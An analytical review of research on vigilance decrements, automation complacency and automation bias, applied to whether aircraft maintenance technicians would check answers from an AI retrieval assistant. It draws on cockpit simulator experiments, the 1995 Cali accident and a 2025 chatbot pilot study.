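Eye-tracking cameras are less intrusive than EEG electrodes, and they may separate two causes of inattention that the EEG studies blurred together. A person can lose track because the session has lasted an hour, or because nothing has needed a response for the past minute. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, varied the two separately. Twelve volunteers in their twenties and early thirties monitored a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change it made followed a rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds.

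After longer waits, people made fewer eye movements, held their gaze longer on each spot and responded more slowly. As the session went on, however, they blinked more often and for longer, and held their gaze on each spot for less time. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, although that result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences between people. Responses did not slow over the session and may have become slightly faster.

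Accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout, but that does not rule out a vigilance decrement. A decrement consists of missed signals, and Ficarella and colleagues left out the changes that people did not respond to at all, about 10% by their count. A break halfway through may also have helped people stay vigilant. The eye measurements are far from accurate enough to serve as a warning system. A classifier that used them to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

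### Hancock's objection

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. He thinks people decline because an experimenter makes them stare at something they would never choose to watch. Some evidence supports him. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better when they control the pace of the task. They also cite a study of mammography, where mistakes have real consequences, in which readers' sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time.

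Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur outside the traditional laboratory task. People supervising automated cars become worse at detecting critical events, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring have found the same. Klein and Feltmate describe a comparable decline in jumping spiders. Resentment of the instructions presumably can't explain that decline, but the spiders were also in a laboratory, watching what researchers chose to show them.

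Incident records provide limited evidence of a vigilance decrement. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's aviation incident database in which 77% of cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. The analysts inferred both the over-reliance and the failure of vigilance from reports written after the event. A report that someone missed something does not show whether they would have caught it an hour earlier.

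Hancock's objection does not remove the problem for a controller who supervises automation, because an employer imposes the monitoring just as an experimenter would. The objection is stronger for lookups, because a technician who asks about a brake valve chose when to ask and wants the answer.

### From a long watch to a short lookup

A lookup differs from Mackworth's task in most of the ways that seem to matter. It can be over in seconds, as with Jo's prototype, and the user starts it, sets the pace and then does something else. Short tasks can still cause vigilance to decline. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe one that produces a clear decline within three minutes, but it shows a continuous stream of images, most of them for 0.8 seconds, and people have to spot the few that stay slightly longer. A lookup in a hangar does not resemble that task. There is little reason to expect a technician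 to be worse at checking the tenth answer of the day than the first simply because nine came before it.

Some jobs around a retrieval assistant resemble a vigilance task. A dispatcher may approve summaries for one flight after another, and an engineer may review a day's logged answers in one sitting. But they usually control their own pace, so laboratory clock tests probably overstate how quickly their performance would decline. An airline could check for a decline by comparing the errors they catch early and late in a session, as long as it also counts the correct answers they question.

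Lost sleep, however, can affect even a short check. The psychomotor vigilance task asks people to press a button as soon as a timer appears on a screen. Klein and Feltmate report that sleep loss has moderate to large effects on performance, even in versions that last three minutes. The task tests reactions rather than reading, but the finding is a reason to worry about a technician checking effectivity at four in the morning, or a captain as tired as the one at San Francisco, even if they have spent only 20 seconds with the tool.

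### Rare errors

The rarity of errors is more likely to carry over than time on task. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. In some rows one disc was slightly larger than the others, and the share of these rows varied between conditions from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people made fewer hits and also fewer false alarms. If both rates fall, c must rise, so people had become more reluctant to report a target. (Klein and Feltmate describe the shift as running the other way, which does not fit the rates they report.)

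Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied the same problem in visual search, where it is called the low-prevalence effect. People looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags miss a larger share of the weapons when few bags contain one. Skinner and Giesbrecht include this work among studies that used the frequency of targets to shift people's criterion. Visual search is closer to a lookup than Mackworth's clock is, because the searcher examines one image at a time and decides when to stop. The effect also does not require a long session.

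The shift can be a reasonable response to rare errors. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. With the dispatcher's early rates, a user would catch 18 of the errors and needlessly query 98 correct answers. With the later rates, the user would catch 15 and needlessly query about 39. The user misses three more errors but makes about 59 fewer unnecessary checks. That may be a good trade for a summary of taxiway closures at an airport with plenty of alternatives, but it would be a terrible one for torque values on flight controls, and the user may not check those more carefully.

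The rarity of errors also affects how airlines should interpret their own trials. If a third of the answers in a trial are wrong, participants will expect errors and look for them. They are likely to catch a larger share than users would in service, where perhaps one answer in fifty is wrong. For the same reason, users of a more accurate tool could catch a smaller share of its errors, although the total number missed could still fall because the tool makes fewer.

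There is some evidence against a strong effect of rarity in aviation tasks. In the drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, people caught 87% of the autopilot's errors in the session with 27 of them, and 92% in the session with only 5. (The paper attaches these results to the wrong sessions, which would mean people caught 23 errors in a session that had five.) However, the 92% is based on only five errors per person. The display also drew an orange circle around an obstacle when the drone came too close to it. Rarity probably matters less when a visible signal accompanies the error, and a maintenance answer gives no such signal when it leaves out a caution.

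All these experiments rest on the assumption that the person looks at the evidence. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett suggested that watchers might miss signals because they had, in effect, decided not to attend to the display. This may be the most important possibility for a retrieval assistant. A technician who compares an answer with the manual has a good chance of noticing a missing step, even late in a shift, but d′ and c are not much use for describing a technician who never opens the manual.

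## Why people check a reliable tool less

A technician who never opens the manual may be relying on experience, because the tool has been right every time so far. The best-known evidence on how such experience changes checking comes from research on simulated cockpit automation that psychologists at the Catholic University of America did for the US Navy and NASA. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave a short first account in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the version that later researchers cite, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

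### Constant and changing reliability

In the 1992 account, 24 adults did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watched four gauges. They did the first two jobs by hand throughout, but software helped with the gauges. When a pointer drifted from its normal position, the software usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds.

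Sometimes the software missed a fault and the green "OK" light stayed on. The person then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. This is a silent failure because it looks like normal operation. An AI's answer to a maintenance question fails in the same way when it leaves out a step.

Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in each block for some of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The software missed an average of 4.5 faults per block for each half, so neither half had more practice at catching them.

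Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the group whose software varied in reliability caught more of the faults that the software missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

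This experiment does not quite show that reliable automation makes operators relax, though people often cite it as proof. Participants whose software caught 87.5% of faults did not do significantly worse than those whose software caught 56.25%, which surprised the researchers. Each level probably had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Constant reliability, however, clearly hurt detection. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view hardens each time the device behaves the same way.

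In other experiments, the level of reliability did have an effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites one in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. They still detected fewer than people who monitored by hand, so a less reliable tool can also reduce checking.

A retrieval assistant probably seems consistently reliable to its users even when its reliability varies. The Cessna tool that Ha and colleagues built was much better at finding specifications than diagrams, but its answers read equally well for both, so a technician would have little reason to be more wary when asking for a diagram.

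### Competing tasks

The 1993 article reports two experiments with 40 people in total. People who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people with three jobs missed them because their attention was on the other two.

The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the software would handle the gauges. But they had warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants must catch whatever it missed. A technician who is told "this will save you time, but always check it" is in much the same position.

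Eye-tracking studies support the attention explanation. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the display. But two attempts to fix this by moving the gauges to the centre of the screen failed, so people can still not attend to a display when it is in front of them.

If an airline tests a retrieval assistant in a quiet office, volunteers with nothing else to do will probably check its answers more often than staff do on a night shift.

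### Experience and the first failure

Job experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it in both experts and novices, and found that practice alone did not remove it.

Researchers know much less about how people behave before they have seen a tool fail. The participants in the 1992 account had to catch at least two faults that the automation missed in every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still limit performance if automation were 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this. A user of a good retrieval assistant could go far longer without meeting a failure. If a tool is wrong once in 200 lookups, and the errors fall at random, about six in ten users will meet no error in their first 100 lookups. Those lookups may matter a great deal because, according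 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

Some people overreact once they notice a failure. Merritt and colleagues describe research on the "perfect automation schema", the belief that automation is infallible. People who held it more strongly lost more trust after an error. A later study split the belief into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. All-or-none thinking predicted the loss of trust, but high expectations did not. A technician who thinks in all-or-none terms might accept every answer until the first bad one and then fall into disuse, which means giving up a tool that would have helped.

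### Differences between people

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, an airline might hope to identify them in advance. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire for this, the complacency-potential rating scale. One of its 16 statements is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Several statements refer to technology that is now obsolete, including video recorders and library card catalogues. Singh and colleagues sorted the statements into four factors using answers from only 139 people, and later researchers have often used a single total score instead.

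Merritt and colleagues also object that the old scale mostly measures trust in machines, whereas complacency is about how closely someone monitors them. They wrote ten new statements and tested them on 475 people recruited online. The statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and the other about monitoring it. Only the monitoring statements predicted how often people said they would check on automation in imaginary busy situations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

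This is a weak basis for selecting staff because the participants didn't monitor anything. Both measures came from the same online survey, so the result shows only that people who approve of monitoring also say they would do it.

Airline pilots report large differences in how closely they check automation. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline about cockpit automation. One reported treating it like a student pilot, and another like a bad copilot. But a pilot with 36 years in jets who checked other pilots' flying wrote that most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data from the instruments. The survey asked for opinions, so it cannot show whether the pilots who described themselves as suspicious caught more errors.

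### Trust and checking

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. How much a person checks a tool can differ from what their trust in it would suggest. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a technician who distrusts the assistant may still skip the check because the aircraft leaves in 40 minutes.

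Trust helps when people know where a system tends to fail. Many of the pilots in Bhana's study said they watched the automation most closely when it changed modes, because they had learned that errors often occurred then. Users of a retrieval assistant would find this harder to do, because its answers rarely show which stage of the search went wrong.

Fluent answers can also lead people to trust a tool more than its accuracy justifies. *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 paper on how people search for information with chatbots, reviews several earlier experiments. In one, people with access to AI fact-checked less when answering medical questions and did worse. In another, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some said they found the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

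The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

None of these people were aviation staff. *Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance* surveyed maintenance workers about how far they trust their AI decision-making tools. But it mostly discusses technologies such as engine diagnostics and automated visual inspection, and workers' answers about trust don't show how often they open the manual.

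### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less is sometimes the right response to a better tool. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > k

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and k is the effort a check takes. L and k must be in the same unit, which can be minutes of working time in a simple case.

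To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, checking saves time on average when an uncaught error would waste more than 2 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about 111 minutes. If the tool is wrong 0.2% of the time, that threshold rises to about eighteen and a half hours. A technician could reasonably skip the check with either tool when looking up which form to use for a warranty claim, where a mistake wastes an hour, but should check with both when looking up a brake procedure.

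The rule also applies to the choice between a quick check and a thorough one. Suppose a glance at the task title and effectivity takes 0.3 minutes and catches 60% of errors, while the full two-minute check catches 90%. With the tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the glance is worthwhile if a missed error would lose more than 25 minutes. Continuing to the full check takes 1.7 more minutes and catches another 30% of errors, so it is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about 283 minutes. Nearly all maintenance lookups have enough at stake to justify at least the glance.

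*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form from a mathematical model of AI agents that pass work to one another. The rule also accounts for mistakes an agent makes when its input is correct. If the agent makes such a mistake with probability g, the benefit of checking the input falls to (1 − g) × p × d × L. Similarly, a technician who confirms the torque value may still set the wrench wrongly. Even a perfect check of the tool's answer has limited value when most errors arise in the work itself.

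If a check takes half as long, the loss from an error needs to be only half as large for the check to be worthwhile. Showing the retrieved passages may be one way to make checks quicker. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they could see those passages.

### A more accurate tool that lets more errors through

The rule assumes that people adjust their checking sensibly. The table shows what can happen if they cut back on checking too much. It compares two imaginary tools over 1,000 lookups, using the same two-minute check, which catches 90% of errors. All the inputs are illustrative.

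| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 (2%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Answers that users check | 90% | 20% |
| Errors that users catch | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| Errors that get through | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Time spent checking | 30 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Users check 90% of tool A's 20 wrong answers and catch 90% of those they check, so they miss 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.8. They check only 20% of tool B's 5 wrong answers and catch the same share of those, so they miss 5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 4.1. Slightly more errors therefore reach the aircraft with tool B, even though it makes a quarter as many.

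A little more checking would reverse this. If users checked 27% of tool B's answers instead of 20%, fewer errors would get through than with tool A. If they kept checking 90%, about one error would get through.

Tool B's users also save more than 23 hours of checking, but with 0.3 extra errors. On these numbers, tool B is the better choice unless avoiding an error is worth more than about 4,700 minutes (78 hours) of checking. But its users should check every answer once avoiding an error is worth more than about 444 minutes. Between those two figures, they check too little but are still better off than with tool A.

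The example also assumes that users pick answers to check at random. People who check answers that look odd will catch more errors than in the example, though this doesn't help with silent failures.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

The users of tool B check one answer in five. That is more than the rule calls for if they lose 100 minutes to an error, but far too little if they lose 10,000. The rate of checking alone therefore cannot show whether they are complacent.

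Discussing the gauge-watching experiments, the engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that an operator who samples a reliable gauge less often may be dividing their attention well, even though they will occasionally miss a fault. On his view, reduced monitoring counts as complacency only if it falls below the optimal rate. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection, from a 2000 paper, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, adds that the optimal rate is very hard to define rigorously.

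*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a model to estimate the best way to divide attention in a simulation where people did several jobs, one of them automated. In the model, the best division was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier participants, those with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which fits the complacency account. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

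Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and argued that the term "complacency" explains nothing. They say it is a folk model that replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, can't be proven false, and is stretched to cover situations it was never meant for. If an investigator writes that a technician missed the wrong effectivity because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is that the technician missed it, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather researchers study what people do than infer their states of mind. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeated the charge of circularity against Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness.

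Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can define and measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and that a large body of experiments supports these concepts. Complacency was not one of the three, so their reply supports the concept of complacency mainly through its link with trust. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which builds a computer model of the effect, concedes part of the criticism, although it is on the opposite side of the dispute from the critics. It says that researchers knew well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it but had no strong psychological theory of it.

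The critics are right about accident reports, where "complacent" often means only that someone missed something. Their case against the experiments is weaker. The 1992 account made a falsifiable prediction, that people would catch fewer faults when the tool's reliability was constant. Researchers measured how many faults people caught and didn't have to infer their state of mind.

It should also be easier to judge whether people check enough with lookups than with gauges, because a technician makes one decision for each answer, while an operator decides again every few seconds which gauge to look at. An airline could log how often people open the source and compare that with the rule to see whether they check less than they should. To do this, it would need p, the tool's error rate in service, which is not yet known.

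### Why staff skip checks when the stakes are high

For work on brakes or flight controls, the airline hardly needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes, or about 70 days. A two-minute check that catches 90% of errors then saves as much time as it takes, even if the tool is wrong only once in 45,000 lookups. The tool's reliability therefore doesn't justify skipping the check. Yet the technicians in Chaparro and colleagues' survey often worked around the manual before they had any AI tool, and there are several likely reasons why people with a tool would do the same.

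People may badly underestimate how often a reliable tool is wrong. If a technician checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A technician who then stops checking also stops learning about the error rate, because an unchecked wrong answer usually looks like a correct one. The gauge experiment had the same flaw. When a participant missed a fault, the program reset it after ten seconds without telling them, so a person who missed most of the faults could finish the session believing that the software had been nearly perfect.

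Technicians also have less to lose from an error than passengers and the airline do. The check takes time now, when the aircraft may already be late, while the loss it guards against will probably never happen. Suppose the tool is wrong 0.2% of the time and a two-minute check catches 90% of its errors. If a missed error would lose the technician the equivalent of 500 minutes, after allowing for the chance that no one traces it back, the check is worth 0.9 minutes to the technician, less than the time it takes. If the same error would lose the airline the equivalent of 100,000 minutes, the check is worth 180 minutes to the airline. A manager who praises fast turnarounds and never asks about checks widens this gap.

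A technician may also count on an inspector to catch the error. If the inspector would catch nine in ten such errors, the technician's own check prevents only a tenth of the loss it would prevent without an inspector. Checking less is then reasonable, as long as the inspector does check and isn't counting on the technician in the same way.

People probably often skip a check without deciding to, though all of these explanations treat skipping it as a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is typically unintentional. The participants who watched the gauges knew that the software missed faults and that catching them was their job, but those whose software had constant reliability still caught few. Teaching technicians the formula would probably not change much, since they would have to remember to apply it when their attention is elsewhere. Some of Bhana's pilots worked around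 this by confirming the automation's settings aloud after every button press, whether or not they had any reason to doubt them.

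## Acting on wrong information from a tool: simulator experiments and one accident

A skipped check does harm only when the answer is wrong and someone acts on it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. A commission error is acting on the tool's wrong output when contrary information was available. A technician who followed the Cessna tool's invented antenna procedure could make both. Leaving the master switch on would be an omission error, and disconnecting the cable first would be a commission error because the manual gave the correct order.

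Much of the evidence comes from 1990s cockpit simulator experiments with checklists, alerts and flight-planning software. A 2025 experiment gave pilots a RAG chatbot, and recent studies of doctors and army cadets tested other kinds of AI advice.

### Electronic checklists and an engine fire

Around 1990, NASA built two electronic checklists for a research simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed the aircraft's state and marked items complete automatically. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared both with a paper checklist in a scenario where airline crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine. A fire warning and the checklist pointed to one engine, but the engine instruments showed that it was recovering and that the other engine was in worse condition.

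Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 75% of crews using the automatic checklist shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those using paper. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on it instead of the aircraft's instruments, and also when they carry out the steps from memory. A technician who knows a job by heart may therefore stop looking for more information, for the same reason as one who has a good search tool.

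The percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes twelve crews from one airline who flew the NASA simulator with the same three kinds of checklist. If this was the same simulation, and four crews used each checklist, then three of the four crews with the automatic version shut down the engine, compared with one of the four with paper. Even if the checklists made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

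### A false alert and professional pilots

A later experiment gave pilots a clearer case of wrong information. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues recruited professional pilots of airliners with computerised displays to fly simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Some of the automation failed without warning during the trips, and at one point the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, none of which was present.

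Aviation Today reports that nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

By their own standard, the pilots should have checked the other indicators before shutting down the engine. Those indicators were on the panel in front of them and would have taken seconds to read. A pilot could still reasonably act on weak evidence of a fire, because shutting down a healthy engine is usually survivable, while ignoring a real fire may not be.

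Some pilots also remembered looking and finding confirmation, and explained their decision by describing signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a phantom memory and suggests that experience contributes to it, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like and see what they expect. Similarly, when an airline investigates a maintenance error, a technician's sincere recollection of having checked the manual is weak evidence that they did, and a log of the pages they opened would be better.

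The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When Mosier and colleagues went back over the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than the failed manipulation, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and a pilot who has just caught an error may be more inclined to report feeling accountable. Adding "you remain responsible for the answer" to an airline's manual is closer to the manipulation that had no significant effect.

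### The same task with and without an aid

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these errors pilots would have made anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with a comparison group. Eighty students did much the same joystick and gauge tasks as in the complacency experiments, but instead of pumping fuel, they pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced each event and gave instructions for responding.

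Across 100 events, the aid failed to alert the students six times and gave them the wrong instruction six other times. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
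| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid's users also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. On average they guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it.

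Students with the aid did better overall (last row of the table), though accounts of this experiment often leave this out. They gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. If errors on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as errors on the others, the aid would have done more harm than good.

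By this calculation, a more reliable aid would look much better. If it failed on only 1% of events and people behaved the same way, an error on a failed event would have to be about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary error to cancel the benefit. A wrong torque value on a flight control could easily be that harmful, and people would probably also check the more reliable aid less.

### Not looking, or looking and not believing

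Skitka distinguishes two ways people could come to follow a wrong instruction from a computer. They might act without looking at the other instruments, or they might look, see the contradiction and give the computer more weight. If a retrieval assistant links to the right manual page, that might help technicians who don't open the manual, but it will do very little for those who read the manual and trust the tool over it.

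The student experiment could not separate these, since it recorded only button presses. Aviation Today lists some of the researchers' own explanations: people take mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority. It adds that a pilot who sees a contradiction may doubt their own understanding before they doubt the machine, particularly if they have not been following events closely. That last explanation seems plausible for a junior technician, who may assume they have the wrong page when the manual disagrees with the assistant's answer.

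### A suggestion that narrows the search

People can also go wrong while they are still weighing alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning program. In the simplest version, pilots sketched their own routes and the program calculated consequences such as fuel use. In another version, pilots could also ask the program for a route within limits they set, for example on turbulence. The most automated version did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

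One of the program's weaknesses was that it treated the weather forecast as certain. In a case where its suggestion was poor, pilots who received it at the start were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to explore for themselves. They also considered fewer alternatives, although they had the same weather display and sketching tools as everyone else.

This route-planning task is closer to a lookup than the engine-fire experiments are. Nobody had to react in seconds, and no instrument directly contradicted the program. A pilot could examine the suggested route, find nothing obviously wrong and accept it without thinking of the better one. Similarly, a technician can confirm that a suggested procedure exists, is current and covers this aircraft, but still fix the wrong component because they accepted the assistant's first answer about what the fault was.

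### Cali, December 1995

One well-known accident involved a lookup. On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was approaching Cali, Colombia. The controller offered a straight-in approach to runway 19, which was quicker than flying past the airport and turning back to the runway the crew had planned for. The flight was about two hours late, and the crew accepted. They then had to descend quickly while finding the chart for the new approach and reprogramming the flight computer.

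The approach passed over a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart identified by the letter R. One of the pilots typed R into the flight computer, which listed the beacons with that identifier. The first was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because the computer's database stored it under its full name. The pilot selected Romeo without getting the other pilot's confirmation, which the airline's procedures required, and the aircraft turned left toward the mountains east of the valley.

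The crew realised something was wrong after about a minute and turned back to the right, but they kept descending. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, they applied full power and pulled up. They did not retract the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Of the 163 people aboard, 159 died.

The retrieval failed because the chart and the database followed different naming rules. The query matched the official chart, and the computer returned a real beacon that used the letter R. A busy pilot would not have noticed the error from the name "Romeo" or the letter beside it, but could have noticed it on the map display, which showed a new course turning away from the airport.

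Colombia's civil aviation authority mainly blamed the crew for planning and flying the approach inadequately and for continuing despite many signs that they should stop. The crew had also lost track of their height, the terrain and the positions of the beacons, and they did not go back to basic radio navigation when navigating by the flight computer became confusing. The investigators did not treat the wrong beacon as the main cause, but they listed the mismatch in names, the hurry to land and the extended speedbrakes as contributing factors.

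They named another fault in the software. When the crew had earlier programmed a direct course to Cali, the computer removed the intermediate points from the display, including Tulua, the beacon that marked the start of the approach. The crew spent time trying to work out where they were relative to Tulua. With a reference point on the screen, they might have noticed sooner that the later turn was wrong.

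In 2000 a US jury assigned 75% of the fault to American Airlines, 17% to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and 8% to Honeywell, which made the flight computer. Any such division is somewhat arbitrary, since the accident required both the wrong beacon and a crew that kept descending while lost. But it seems right that the suppliers bore part of the fault, because they had time to correct the mismatch, while the crew had to discover it in flight at night.

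Mosier describes in general terms the kind of check the crew missed. Early pilots judged their position by looking outside, but at night or in cloud the pilots of a modern airliner have to check whether the displays agree with one another and with the plan. This takes deliberate analysis, but a display that looks simple can encourage people to accept it at a glance. In a later experiment, she and her colleagues found that pilots took longer and checked more when information conflicted. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately.

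Crews had described similar distractions in less serious cases. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* quotes incident reports that an FAA team collected in 1996. One pilot wrote that "my first priority was data entry" rather than awareness of the situation. In another report, a crew missed an assigned altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was programming the flight computer.

### A chatbot in the cockpit: the 2025 MIT study

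*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested a RAG chatbot with 23 volunteers, most of them private pilots, in two simulator scenarios based on real accidents. The pilots flew a Beech G36, a six-seat, single-engine aircraft, in Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020 with physical controls.

Arnold and colleagues randomly assigned the pilots to one of two assistants. One was Claude 3 Opus, a language model from early 2024, which answered typed or spoken questions and had a searchable collection of aircraft manuals, instructional videos and runway information. The other was LISA, an alerting agent the researchers had built. LISA monitored the state of the simulated aircraft, compared it with accident and incident reports, and gave short warnings without being asked.

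Both scenarios simulated a 39°C day at Telluride, a high mountain airport in Colorado. Hot, thin air reduces lift and engine power, and the researchers also loaded the aircraft to its maximum legal weight. Before flying, the pilots could plan for as long as they wanted, using the aircraft's 419-page handbook, a web browser and an ordinary version of Claude.

In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was on the engine speed gauge, which showed 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of 2,650 to 2,700. The pilot had to abandon the take-off to pass. Every pilot with the chatbot took off, lost control and crashed, while 80% of the pilots with LISA avoided this.

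The experimenters then explained the engine failure and started the second scenario, in which the engine worked normally and pilots had up to two attempts. The aircraft began at the start of runway 09. The wind favoured that runway, but the runway sloped uphill and led into a canyon, so runway 27, in the opposite direction, was safer. The handbook also specified flaps up in these conditions, whereas most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered. To pass, pilots had to climb to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. All the pilots with LISA passed, compared with 36% of those with the chatbot.

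By then, nine of the eleven pilots with the chatbot had stopped using it. Many in this group found its answers too long and gave up after a few exchanges. The other two asked about the flaps, and the chatbot gave them advice that would have been right for a typical training aircraft. The advice confirmed what they already believed, and they set the flaps accordingly, lost control and crashed.

At least one of these two pilots seems to have had doubts and asked the chatbot to settle them, as a careful pilot should. The right answer was in the approved data, which the researchers had loaded into the chatbot's collection. Arnold and colleagues do not report whether the search missed the page or the model failed to use it. Either way, the chatbot shared the pilot's general knowledge, so asking it was not an independent check. Newer models have far more knowledge than Claude 3 Opus did, but Yuan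 and colleagues found in their cockpit benchmark that such models can still answer from general flying knowledge instead of the handbook.

The wrong advice cannot explain most of the crashes, however. If 36% of eleven pilots passed, then four passed and seven crashed. Two of the seven had followed the chatbot. The other nine pilots did not use it, and five of them crashed. Even if the chatbot's advice made no difference, there would be about a 38% chance that both of its users were among the seven who crashed. The case that the advice contributed to their crashes rests on the mechanism, which is that the wrong flap setting reduced the aircraft's performance when there was none to spare.

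The first scenario is also hard to interpret as evidence about chatbots. The pilots missed a low reading on a gauge, and a chatbot that waits for questions could not help someone who had no question to ask. This looks like an omission error, but we can't call it one without knowing that pilots with no assistant would have noticed the gauge. Arnold and colleagues did not include a group without an assistant because they wanted every participant to believe that they were testing an AI system. That is a sensible reason, but it means the study can't show whether the chatbot was worse than no assistant.

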